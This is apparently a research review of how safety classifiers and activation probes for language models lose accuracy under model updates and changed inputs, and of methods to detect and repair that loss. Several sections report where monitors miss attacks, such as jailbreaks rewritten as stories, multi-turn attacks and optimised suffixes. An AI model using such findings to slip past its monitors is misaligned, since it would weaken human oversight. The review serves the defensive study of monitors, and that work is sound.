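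Several studies published since June 2026 have trained a probe on one version of a model and applied it unchanged to another. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on models changed by quantisation, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory, or by LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute. QLoRA combines the two. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) also tested fine-tuned models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested distilled models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested probes across 16 updates between publicly released models.

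| Study | Update | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Duan | Quantisation | Median −0.002 to −0.006 |
| Duan | LoRA | Median −0.037 |
| Duan | QLoRA | Median −0.057 |
| Bakker and Louizos | LoRA and QLoRA, Qwen2.5-3B | About −0.08 to −0.10 |
| Tsatsos | Distillation | −0.011 to +0.010 |
| Shire and Kim | Public releases | At most 0.006 either way |

AUROC did not fall close to 0.50 in any of these cases. In the distilled models, the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, about as much as in the simulation, but AUROC barely changed. This may be partly because a real update shifts the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, whereas random noise scatters them.

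Some probes did much worse than the medians suggest. With LoRA, 43% of Duan's probes lost at least five points of AUROC and 14% ended below 0.70. Losses also varied by task. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least five points, compared with 36% for harmful prompts and 8% for a test of whether a dangerous-sounding prompt is really unsafe. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered nearly all of the lost AUROC, so the model's activations still contained the information, but the old probes no longer extracted it as accurately.

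Oddly, small fine-tuning runs did more damage than full public releases. Probe design may partly explain this. Duan's probes read only the last token, at six fixed layers, and were trained on at most 700 prompts. Shire and Kim averaged over tokens, chose the best layer and trained on 3,200 prompts. At layers they had not chosen, their probes lost up to 11 points. Shire and Kim regard the difference between the studies as unexplained.

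### The ranking survives but the threshold does not

A probe can keep nearly the same AUROC after a model is updated and still flag far more harmless prompts. Shire and Kim set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept that threshold after the update. When they moved a probe from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions, its AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911, but its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 15.1%.

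A uniform shift in the scores would have this effect. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Suppose an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations. The threshold is then 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and 15% of harmless prompts exceed it. The scores of harmful prompts rise equally, so AUROC is unchanged. The real updates also changed the spread of the scores, and Shire and Kim needed both changes to account for most of the results.

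Scores can also fall. Between two later versions of Mistral's model, recall dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and at least halved in one. Most of the large changes occurred when a base model was turned into an assistant, but those tests also used a different prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the cause.

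Resetting the threshold requires only stored harmless prompts. Shire and Kim report results for nine of the 18 tests. In all nine, running 1,000 stored prompts through the new model and choosing a new threshold brought the false positive rate back to within 2% of its target. The reset doesn't necessarily restore recall, which was 40% before the first Mistral update and 35% after the update and reset.

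Other designs are meant to make the probe's input less dependent on the model version. Bakker and Louizos describe each prompt by how similar its activations are to those of fixed reference prompts, which substantially reduced the loss after fine-tuning. Their best version also read six layers, so the reference prompts may not account for all of the improvement. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of several models into a common form. One set of probes shared by four models had an average AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.963 for probes fitted to each model separately. All four models contributed training data, so these figures don't measure transfer to a new model.

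### Probes and text classifiers on the same shifts

Kramár and colleagues gave the same test prompts to their rolling-window probe and to two Gemini models that read the text and followed written instructions.

| | Rolling-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.0% | 6.1% | 55.4% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3% | 13.5% | 27.4% |
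| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% | 41.8% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% | 25.5% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Which approach transfers better depends on the type of attack. Flash is much better than the probe at recognising an attack spread over a conversation or hidden in a story, while the probe is better at recognising known jailbreaks. Flash Lite misses more than half of the long attacks, so a classifier that reads text can still miss attacks in long inputs. Some differences may reflect how readily each classifier flags an input, since the probe also flags fewer harmless security questions. The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the Gemini models had only instructions.

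McKenzie and colleagues made a more equal comparison by fine-tuning text classifiers on the same synthetic conversations as their probes. The probes beat a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B, but a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B tended to have a higher AUROC, even though the probes read the activations of a model with nearly nine times as many parameters. At a 1% false positive rate, the best language model of any kind detected 55% of high-stakes conversations, and the best probe detected 43%. The probes' clearest advantage was that they needed only about a millionth of the computation.

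Text classifiers handle model updates better than probes do, at least for prompts. A classifier that reads only the user's words gets the same input after the chatbot changes, whereas a probe, which reads the model's activations, needs its threshold checked after each update. The advantage is smaller for answers, because a new model also writes differently.

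## Can a loss of accuracy be detected and explained in deployment?

A model update happens on a known date, so a team running a probe knows when to check it. But because users, programmers and attackers change their habits without notice, the team also has to find out whether the inputs have changed, whether the classifier has become less accurate, and why.

A change in a classifier's inputs and a loss of accuracy can each occur without the other. A new clause in a content policy changes the correct labels but not the AI's answers, so no test on unlabelled answers can detect it. A new formatting tool may change the layout of every function in a project without reducing the accuracy of a detector that ignores layout. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that teams commonly track changes in the data because labels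 are late or missing, but that detecting a change doesn't show how it affects the model.

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that late labels are also a problem for malware detectors. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) considers only methods that analyse the data directly, without labels. Measuring distance from the training data, as Ievtushenko and colleagues did for vulnerability detectors, also needs no labels.

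### The same unlabelled data can fit a gain or a loss

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that, for an arbitrary classifier, labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine the target accuracy only if an assumption about the shift lets them determine P(Y | X) in the target as well. Knowing that the shift is either covariate shift or label shift, without knowing which, isn't enough.

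The classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate shows why. On a balanced source, it flags 47.5% of cases and misclassifies 7.5%. Suppose it flags 10% of target cases, and we know nothing else about them.

| | If the shift is label shift | If the shift is covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | 90% recall, 5% false positives | 94.7% of flagged and 9.5% of other cases are harmful |
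| Base rate in the target | 5.9% | 18.0% |
| Error rate in the target | 5.3% | 9.1% |

The classifier's accuracy rises in one column and falls in the other, and we could not find out which column is right by collecting more unlabelled cases.

### Testing whether the scores have changed

A simple test for changed inputs compares the classifier's recent scores with scores from a period when it worked well. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is

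D = max |F_recent(s) − F_reference(s)|

where F(s) is the share of scores at or below s, and the maximum is over all values of s. If 90% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are below 0.2, D is at least 0.3.

Jun Wen Leong tested a monitor of this kind in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*. The monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and recalculates D after every prompt. Testing this often makes a false alarm more likely, so Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, noted the highest D in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these values.

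The test used four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller models, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of one new kind. The five new kinds were paraphrased harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, harmful passages inside long harmless texts, public jailbreaks, and harmful prompts with suffixes optimised to fool a classifier.

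In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a parallel, unchanged stream. With the 100-score window, the alarm came after 39.7 new prompts on average. The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 changed streams. The other 13.2% of runs failed because it had raised an alarm before the change or on the unchanged stream.

However, the base rate also changed, because the streams went from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Even a perfect classifier would set off the alarm, since it gives harmful prompts higher scores. In one of Leong's experiments with DeBERTa, the threshold was 0.29. If every harmful prompt scored above every harmless one, a 100-score window would reach that threshold after about 29 harmful prompts. DeBERTa's average delay for the five kinds of prompt, over both window sizes, was 24 to 37 prompts. Leong accepts that the test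 measures a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

When a classifier fails, its scores may not change. Leong also tested 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had fooled DeBERTa. DeBERTa scored most of them at about 0.01, like harmless prompts, and its monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. With only 22 prompts, a change would have been hard to detect even if the scores had risen. Llama Guard's scores did rise, and its monitor still missed the prompts in 26 of 40 runs.

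Harmless changes cause false alarms. When Leong mixed in other harmless traffic, such as creative writing and longer conversations, the false alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises shift tests in general for such false alarms and tracks disagreement between models instead, an idea related to Rosenfeld and Garg's critic. The method's guarantee also depends on assumptions about the shift.

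Slow changes are hard to detect with a sliding window because old scores drop out of it. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, paraphrased harmful prompts had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor caught them in at least 80% of runs. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts to detect them. Its false alarm rate is unclear because it raised an alarm on every mixed harmless stream in one experiment but on only 6.6% in another.

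### Prediction sets under shift

After an alarm, a system could send the cases it can no longer judge reliably to a human. Conformal prediction is one way to choose them. It gives each input a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate, here 90%:

1. For each labelled calibration example, compute a, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label.
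2. Find the value q that about 90% of these numbers don't exceed.
3. For a new input, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.
4. Ask a human if the set contains both labels or neither.

If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration examples, its value of a is equally likely to have any rank among theirs. The set therefore contains the correct label about 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is, but a worse classifier leaves more cases for a human to decide.

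A shift breaks this guarantee. With two labels, a is above ½ exactly when the classifier is wrong, so in the two-style example q = ½ would cover 92.5% of source cases but only 82.5% of target cases. Importance weights correct this by counting each style A example in step 2 as 0.56 examples and each style B example as 5. The weighted share of examples with a ≤ ½ is then 82.5%, so q has to rise above ½ to reach 90%, and more inputs get both labels.

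Leong tried this with estimated weights. After the change to paraphrased prompts, only 39.5% of DeBERTa's prediction sets contained the correct label, and weighting raised this to 78.5%. Weighting raised Llama Guard's figure only from 17.5% to 19%. For every classifier except DeBERTa, the source and target embeddings were perfectly separable, so the weights of all 300 calibration examples fell towards zero. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so every example received a weight of 0.1, which is the same as no weighting. The effective sample size was therefore 300, the highest possible value, and a team that relied on it would not have noticed the problem.

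Part of the separation came from the size of the embeddings. When Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's embeddings of harmless prompts into two groups, a classifier still separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but with only about chance accuracy on held-out ones.

Reducing the embeddings to 32 principal components kept the weights from collapsing on the public jailbreaks. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct label, rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 components, the weights still collapsed for both models. Leong didn't measure coverage with fewer components on the other shifts.

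These gains may be worth less than they seem. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones harmful, so covariate shift was not the only change. A set with both labels always counts as correct, and Leong didn't measure how many sets had both, so the higher coverage could largely mean more work for human reviewers.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues also propose a method for estimating accuracy without target labels. It sets a confidence threshold t so that the share of source cases with confidence below t equals the source error rate. The share of target cases with confidence below t is the estimated target error. For example, suppose a detector misclassifies 7.5% of source functions and its confidence is below 0.7 for 7.5% of all source functions. The threshold is then 0.7, and if 17.5% of target functions fall below it, the estimated target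 error is 17.5%. On image and text benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

The method assumes that the same threshold t still works in the target. The share of low-confidence cases has to rise and fall with the error rate, though those cases don't have to be the ones the classifier gets wrong. If the detector is as confident about a new style of code as about the old one, the estimate won't change, however many mistakes the detector makes.

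Prompt-injection detectors seem to violate this assumption. *Confidently Wrong* set three detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested them on jailbreaks and on instructions hidden in documents. Whether a detector missed 8% or 97% of the attacks, its average confidence that the missed ones were harmless was at least 99%. This was almost inevitable because the thresholds were between 0.004 and 0.028, so a detector could miss an attack only if it gave a probability of more than 97% that the text was harmless.

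The scores of all attacks are better evidence because they don't depend on the threshold. The larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 gave scams and misinformation hidden in documents an average attack probability of about 9%. Its low expected calibration error on that test, 0.062, doesn't show that it could recognise these attacks. Only 60 of the 838 texts were attacks, so a program that gave every text a probability of zero would have an error of 0.072.

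Overconfidence also varies between guard models. According to *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard is among the most accurate on held-out benchmarks but makes many of its errors with over 90% confidence. LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well a text fits each label, makes fewer such errors.

### Predicting a guard model's mistakes

In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) train a separate model to predict whether a guard model's verdict is right. They designed it for services whose privacy rules prevent people from reading users' inputs. They ran held-out-dataset tests on 13 datasets. The table shows the accuracy of two of their predictors. Always predicting that the verdict is right would give a score equal to the guard model's own accuracy.

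| Guard model | Its own accuracy | GPT-5.4 with solved examples, best version | Fine-tuned Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 82.7% | 76.2% |

When there are only two labels, predicting that a verdict is wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. GPT-5.4 was therefore a second safety classifier, and the gain of about 25 points for Granite Guardian mainly shows that GPT-5.4 is better at the task. A service that can run GPT-5.4 on every input might as well use its verdicts directly.

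The smaller models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of at least 0.2, so Faulkner and colleagues advise against using them to estimate overall accuracy. The probabilities are more useful for ranking verdicts. The fifth of verdicts that Phi-4 rated most likely to be correct were right about 29 percentage points more often than the fifth it rated least likely. With the best model for each guard, a service could accept 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10% and send the rest for further checks. Measuring a guard model's accuracy still requires labelling a random sample of its verdicts, because labelling only the doubtful ones would give too low an estimate.

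### How many labels are enough?

Suppose a team knows a classifier's old error rate, e₀, and wants to notice a rise to e₁. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The number of random labelled cases it needs is about

n = [1.645 √(e₀(1 − e₀)) + 0.84 √(e₁(1 − e₁))]² / (e₁ − e₀)²

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 150 |
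| 90% | 85% | 250 |
| 80% | 75% | 420 |

Most teams can collect enough labels to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%. This takes about 540 labels from each population if the old accuracy is also estimated from a sample of that size.

Checking recall takes many more labels when harm is rare. Detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 85% takes 250 harmful cases, which means labelling about 25,000 random cases at a base rate of 1%. Accuracy is no substitute, because at that base rate it would drop by only 0.4 points if recall fell from 90% to 50%.

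Repeated checks need more labels to keep false alarms rare. If a team runs a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. Lowering each test's false alarm rate to 0.1% keeps the yearly chance near 5%, but raises the number of labels needed each week from 250 to about 600. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats the whole sequence as one test. It compares the running error with the error level at which the model performed satisfactorily, and aims to detect an excessive rise quickly while controlling false alarms.

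### Dividing the loss

With some target labels, a team can also ask where a loss came from. In the two-style example, the move from 10% to 50% style B raised the total error from 7.5% to 17.5%. Now suppose the error on style B also rises from 30% to 40%, perhaps because the new project checks arguments differently. The total becomes

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%.

The change in the mix adds 17.5 − 7.5 = 10 points to the error rate, and the changed relation between code and label adds 22.5 − 17.5 = 5 points. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from this division. The team can calculate the 10 points before anyone labels a target function, but it needs labels to measure the 5 points. It needs fewer if it labels only style B, where about 140 functions are enough to detect a rise in error from 30% to 40%. Detecting the rise in total error from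 17.5% to 22.5% takes about 380 randomly chosen functions.

How much of the increase in error is attributed to each change depends on which change is counted first. If the rise in error on style B is counted first, while style B is still 10% of the code, it adds 1 point to the total error, and the change in the mix then adds 14.

Cai and colleagues use a different order so that they can compare the two relations only on inputs that both populations contain. If p and q are the source and target probabilities of an input, they define a shared distribution proportional to

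p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large only where both p and q are. In the example, the shared distribution is 79% style A and 21% style B, and the loss divides like this:

| Step | Error before | Error after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source mix to the shared mix, with the old error rates | 7.5% | 10.1% | 2.6 |
| From the old error rates to the new ones, in the shared mix | 10.1% | 12.2% | 2.1 |
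| From the shared mix to the target mix, with the new error rates | 12.2% | 22.5% | 10.3 |

The changed relation now accounts for 2.1 points instead of 5, because style B makes up a fifth of the shared distribution but half of the target. Both calculations are correct, so a claim that concept shift caused a third of a loss means little without the method used to calculate it.

The weights come from the classifier that tells the two populations apart. When the samples are of equal size, Cai and colleagues weight each source example by its probability of being from the target, and each target example by its probability of being from the source. These weights can't exceed 1, unlike ordinary importance weights, which can become very large.

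Cai and colleagues tried the method on census records, training a model to predict employment in West Virginia and applying it in Maryland. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The change in how employment relates to the model's inputs accounted for 6.3 points of the drop, with a standard error of about 1, and changes in the mix of people accounted for about 2. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. Including it raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A vulnerability detector that sees a function without its callers could lose accuracy for the same reason.

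The method also helped explain why matching features had failed on satellite images. In an ordinary network, changes in the distribution of features accounted for the whole 7.4-point loss of accuracy. Training the network to match the two populations' features reduced that part to 1.7 points, but the part due to a changed relation between features and labels rose from zero to 5.3. The total loss hardly changed, which is broadly consistent with Zhao and colleagues' theory.

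The division works only for averages such as the error rate, not for F1. It also needs the two populations to overlap. Two software projects overlap only when their functions are described coarsely, and anything the description leaves out could show up as a changed relation.

### Losses in subgroups

A small average loss of accuracy can hide a large loss in part of the population. SHIFT, a method from Singh and colleagues, tests whether any subgroup above a chosen size has lost more than a chosen amount of accuracy. It tests separately for losses caused by changed inputs and losses caused by a changed relation between inputs and labels. A search through many subgroups will always find one that did badly by chance, so SHIFT searches one half of the data and tests the subgroups it finds on the other half.

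One test of SHIFT used a classifier of toxic online comments. The classifier's accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mentioned women than on other comments, but SHIFT found evidence of a subgroup, at least 5% of the comments, where accuracy had fallen by more than 5 points because of changed inputs. Within this subgroup, the comments that mentioned women discussed politics, race and identity more often. SHIFT found no significant loss from a changed relation between inputs and labels, though this doesn't rule one out.

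Singh and colleagues recommend subgroups of at least 100 cases. By the formula above, a fall from 90% accuracy would have to be about eight points or more to be detected reliably with 100 labelled cases, so smaller losses in small subgroups will often go unnoticed.

A fault in the data sometimes causes the loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital. Its accuracy was 6.1 points lower at a second hospital, and 15.4 points lower in a subgroup with 42% of the patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected this, the loss from changed inputs was no longer significant.

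A fault and a real change in the population can look the same in the data. Leest and colleagues therefore reproduce both on older labelled data to estimate the classifier's current accuracy and how much repairing the fault would improve it. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating faults and population changes separately generally improved both estimates.

Text classifiers have such faults too. In Leong's study, the software cut every new prompt to its first 1,000 characters, so for two thirds of the long texts with a harmful passage, the classifiers received only the harmless text around it. The monitor still raised alarms, but anyone who took them as a sign of a new kind of attack would have been wrong about the cause.

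## Which methods improve performance on a new population?

Repairing a fault in the data, as Singh and colleagues did with the hospital records, can restore lost accuracy. If the population itself has changed, the team has to change the classifier, and its options depend on whether it has no data from the target population, only unlabelled inputs, or some labelled examples.

### More varied sources

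Without target data, the simplest method is to train on more kinds of source data. This works when the added data differ from the original training data in the same way the target does. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, but only 1% after they added long prompts to its training data. Other kinds of variety can help less. Fomin's probes still lost at least eight points of AUROC on held-out datasets, despite being trained on all the others.

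A team can also create variety by altering its training examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe this as removing features, because a classifier that sees each picture in several colours learns to ignore colour. Replacing the names programmers chose in their code with neutral ones works the same way, although it recovered little of the performance lost between FFmpeg and QEMU.

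### Protecting the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a classifier can do very badly on a rare group without much effect on the total. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

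min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

where θ stands for the classifier's parameters and g runs over groups that the designer has defined. If the target is any mixture of these groups, its expected loss can't exceed that of the worst group. In the two-style example, rule 1 errs on up to 30% of a style and rule 2 on up to 15%, so group DRO picks rule 2 without knowing the target mix. It offers no protection against style C, which is missing from the source.

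To counter a shortcut with group DRO, the designer makes a group for each combination of label and cue. In the example of layout and topic, a classifier that follows the layout gets every harmful email wrong, while one that follows the topic gets 20% of each group wrong. Group DRO therefore selects the classifier that follows the topic, even though the layout is the better cue in the source as a whole. But group DRO only works here if the training data includes some harmful emails, and there are none if all the emails come from a harmless dataset, as in part of Fomin's collection.

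Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with known shortcuts. The first was to tell water birds from land birds when the birds were pasted onto backgrounds that usually matched. The second was to recognise hair colour in photographs where few men were blond. The third used BERT to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. In the training data for that task, words such as "never" predict a contradiction. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

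| Task | Ordinary training, perfect fit | Group DRO, near-perfect fit | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Hair colour | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

Group DRO makes little difference on two of the tasks when the network fits almost every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. The effect of importance weights fades in deep networks for a similar reason. With early stopping, group DRO improves on the better of the two ordinary results by 12 points on the text task and by more on the others. Average accuracy on the text task falls by only 1.4 points. But the test examples came from the same groups as the training data, so these results are evidence about a changed mix of groups, not about unfamiliar text.

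### What happened when researchers tuned plain training properly

Many other methods try to learn what several sources have in common, in the hope that it also holds in the target. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared eight of them, including group DRO, with plain training, which pools the sources. Their benchmark, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and sketches. They trained each network on all but one domain and tested it on the one left out. They gave every method the same kind of network and 20 random choices of settings, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

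Plain training averaged 67.0%, and the best specialised method averaged 67.2%. Earlier papers had reported larger gains, but over weaker versions of plain training.

The results also depended on how the researchers chose the settings. Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every source. On one of the datasets, which contains digits whose colour is a shortcut, it scored 51.8% with settings chosen on source data and 70.2% with settings chosen on target labels. Plain training rose only from 52.0% to 58.5%. Invariant risk minimisation could evidently find a better classifier, but the researchers could not identify the settings that produced it from source data alone.

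Newer work has the same problem. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports top results on the real image datasets in DomainBed, but it used validation data from the target domain to choose settings. Its results therefore don't show how well the method would work for a team without target labels.

A better network can help as much as a specialised method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists results on four of the DomainBed datasets. With the network that DomainBed used, plain training averaged 59.8% and the best specialised method 61.9%. Plain training with a newer network also averaged 61.9%, although it did worse on one of the datasets. The paper lists 52.2% for domain-adversarial training, the method described below, but DomainBed's own results for that method on the same datasets average 59.2%.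 Tuning can therefore matter more than the choice of method.

Some gains also depend on training only part of the network. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points when only the last part of the network was trained. In a test that trained the whole network, its method scored 95.0% and plain training scored 95.1%.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. The researchers trained 7,402 networks and chose all settings on source data. The table shows accuracy on three of the tasks.

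| Task | Plain training | Best of eight specialised methods | Trained on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, from video, sound and text | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |
| Actions in kitchens, from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Motor faults, from vibration and sound | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but not for motor faults. No method was reliably better across tasks, which is a stronger objection than the size of the gains. The best method for the kitchen videos came last on motor faults, below plain training, and four of the eight methods did worse than plain training on sentiment. Without labels from the target population, a team would have had no good way to pick the right method.

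### Hiding the shift from a detector

Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, and many DomainBed methods require a domain label. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses only the order in which the data was collected. If the population changed during collection, features that show no sign of the change may be stable.

A shift detector measures how far each new example's features are from the nearest other example so far, and ranks this distance among the earlier ones. Without a shift, every rank is equally likely. The detector bets against this, so its winnings grow when the ranks are uneven. Training then minimises

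average loss on the labels + γ × average winnings

where γ sets the importance of hiding the shift. In one test, the colour of a digit agreed with its label 90% of the time in the first half of the training data, 60% in the second half and 10% in the target. Plain training relied on the colour and failed on the target. Majumdar's method did about as well as invariant risk minimisation, which needs to know when the change happened.

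The other two tests used artificial points and a simulated robot, so there is no evidence yet for text or code. The method can remove only shortcuts that varied during data collection. In Majumdar's example, a robot trained with tables in various shades of blue and green might still fail when the amount of red changes.

Malware archives would be a natural place to try the method because they record dates. If the share of malware also changed over time, one would need the version that hides changes within each class, because hiding a change in the base rate would remove information about the label.

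### Domain-adversarial training

*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) uses unlabelled target inputs to learn features that look alike in both populations. The method has three parts: a network that computes features, a classifier that predicts the label from them, and a second classifier that predicts which population an input came from. Its objective is

E = L_label − γ (L_source + L_target)

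L_label is the average loss on the source labels. L_source and L_target are the second classifier's average losses on inputs from each population. The feature network and the label classifier minimise E, while the population classifier maximises it by making its own losses small. Each training step works like this:

1. Compute features for a labelled source example and an unlabelled target example.
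2. Adjust the label classifier to predict the source label better.
3. Adjust the population classifier to tell the two examples apart better.
4. Adjust the feature network to make the label easier to predict and the population harder to predict.

Step 4 needs only a small change to ordinary training. A "gradient reversal layer" between the features and the population classifier passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back.

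Setting γ to zero gives plain training without adaptation. We can't tell from the source labels which γ is best for the target, and Zhao and colleagues showed that target error can reach 100% even when the features match perfectly. In Fomin's tests on prompt attacks, a version of the method that hid which dataset each example came from gained 0.4 points.

### Adapting a vulnerability detector to another project

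Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Cross Project Software Vulnerability Detection via Domain Adaptation and Max-Margin Principle*, tested domain-adversarial training on code. They trained detectors on labelled functions from FFmpeg, the VLC media player or the Pidgin chat program, and on unlabelled functions from an image library, either LibPNG or LibTIFF. They tested the detectors on the remaining 20% of the image library's functions. Their own method, DAM2P, also learns a boundary that separates vulnerable from safe labelled functions by the widest possible margin while it matches features between the two projects. The table shows F1 scores.

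| Source and target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | DAM2P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin to LibPNG | 66.7 | 76.9 | 87.5 |
| FFmpeg to LibPNG | 75.0 | 84.2 | 93.3 |
| VLC to LibPNG | 54.6 | 70.6 | 80.0 |
| FFmpeg to LibTIFF | 52.9 | 62.1 | 72.7 |
| Pidgin to LibTIFF | 56.4 | 59.3 | 72.7 |
| Average | 61.1 | 70.6 | 81.3 |

Adaptation helped on all five pairs, but the tests were tiny. LibPNG has only 43 vulnerable functions, so a fifth of the dataset contains about nine. Nguyen and colleagues say they averaged five runs, yet many of the percentages match counts from a single sample of about 100 functions. For FFmpeg to LibPNG, the scores of 84.2 and 93.3 are consistent with three false alarms and one false alarm, respectively, and no missed vulnerable functions.

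Nguyen and colleagues hid the target labels during training but don't explain how they chose the settings for each test. They recommend ranges based on how the settings affected F1 on the target projects, so anyone who adopts those ranges is using some information from target labels.

The base rates are another reason for caution. About 0.5% of Pidgin's functions are vulnerable, compared with 7.2% of LibPNG's. DAM2P's recall and false positive rate imply that it flagged about 7% of LibPNG's functions. If the two projects' features had matched exactly, it would have flagged the same share of Pidgin's functions, and its error rate there would have been nearly 7%. The features probably matched only partly, which would have allowed the detector to work on both projects.

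All the detectors in this comparison used a small recurrent network without pretraining, so the gains could be smaller for a pretrained model such as CodeBERT. The study also doesn't test transfer between programming languages, because all five projects are written mainly in C.

### Combining source and target labels

A team with some target labels can train on both populations and decide how much each should count. Ben-David and colleagues minimise a weighted combination of the two error rates,

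α ε_T(h) + (1 − α) ε_S(h)

where α = 0 uses only source labels and α = 1 only target labels. Leaving out constants, their upper bound on the resulting target error is

2B √[α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)] + 2(1 − α)A

Here β is the target's share of the labelled examples. A consists mainly of half the divergence plus λ, as in their bound for source labels alone. B is roughly √(D/m), where D is the VC dimension and m the number of labelled examples. The first term accounts for error from having limited data, and it is smallest when every example counts equally. The second term accounts for error from relying on the wrong population, which more source data cannot reduce.

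Once there are at least D/A² target labels, the bound is lowest at α = 1, so it is best to ignore the source completely. Ben-David and colleagues give an example with D = 1,601 and A = 0.715, for which the threshold is about 3,130 labels. With 10,000 source examples, their formula for the best α gives these results:

| Target labels | Best α | Weight of one target example compared with one source example |
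|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.14 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.56 | 6.5 |
| 3,130 or more | 1 | Source ignored |

If the populations were more similar, with A = 0.1, the source data would remain useful up to 160,000 target labels. A source dataset can also be too small to be worth using, because a small one adds its bias without reducing the sampling error much.

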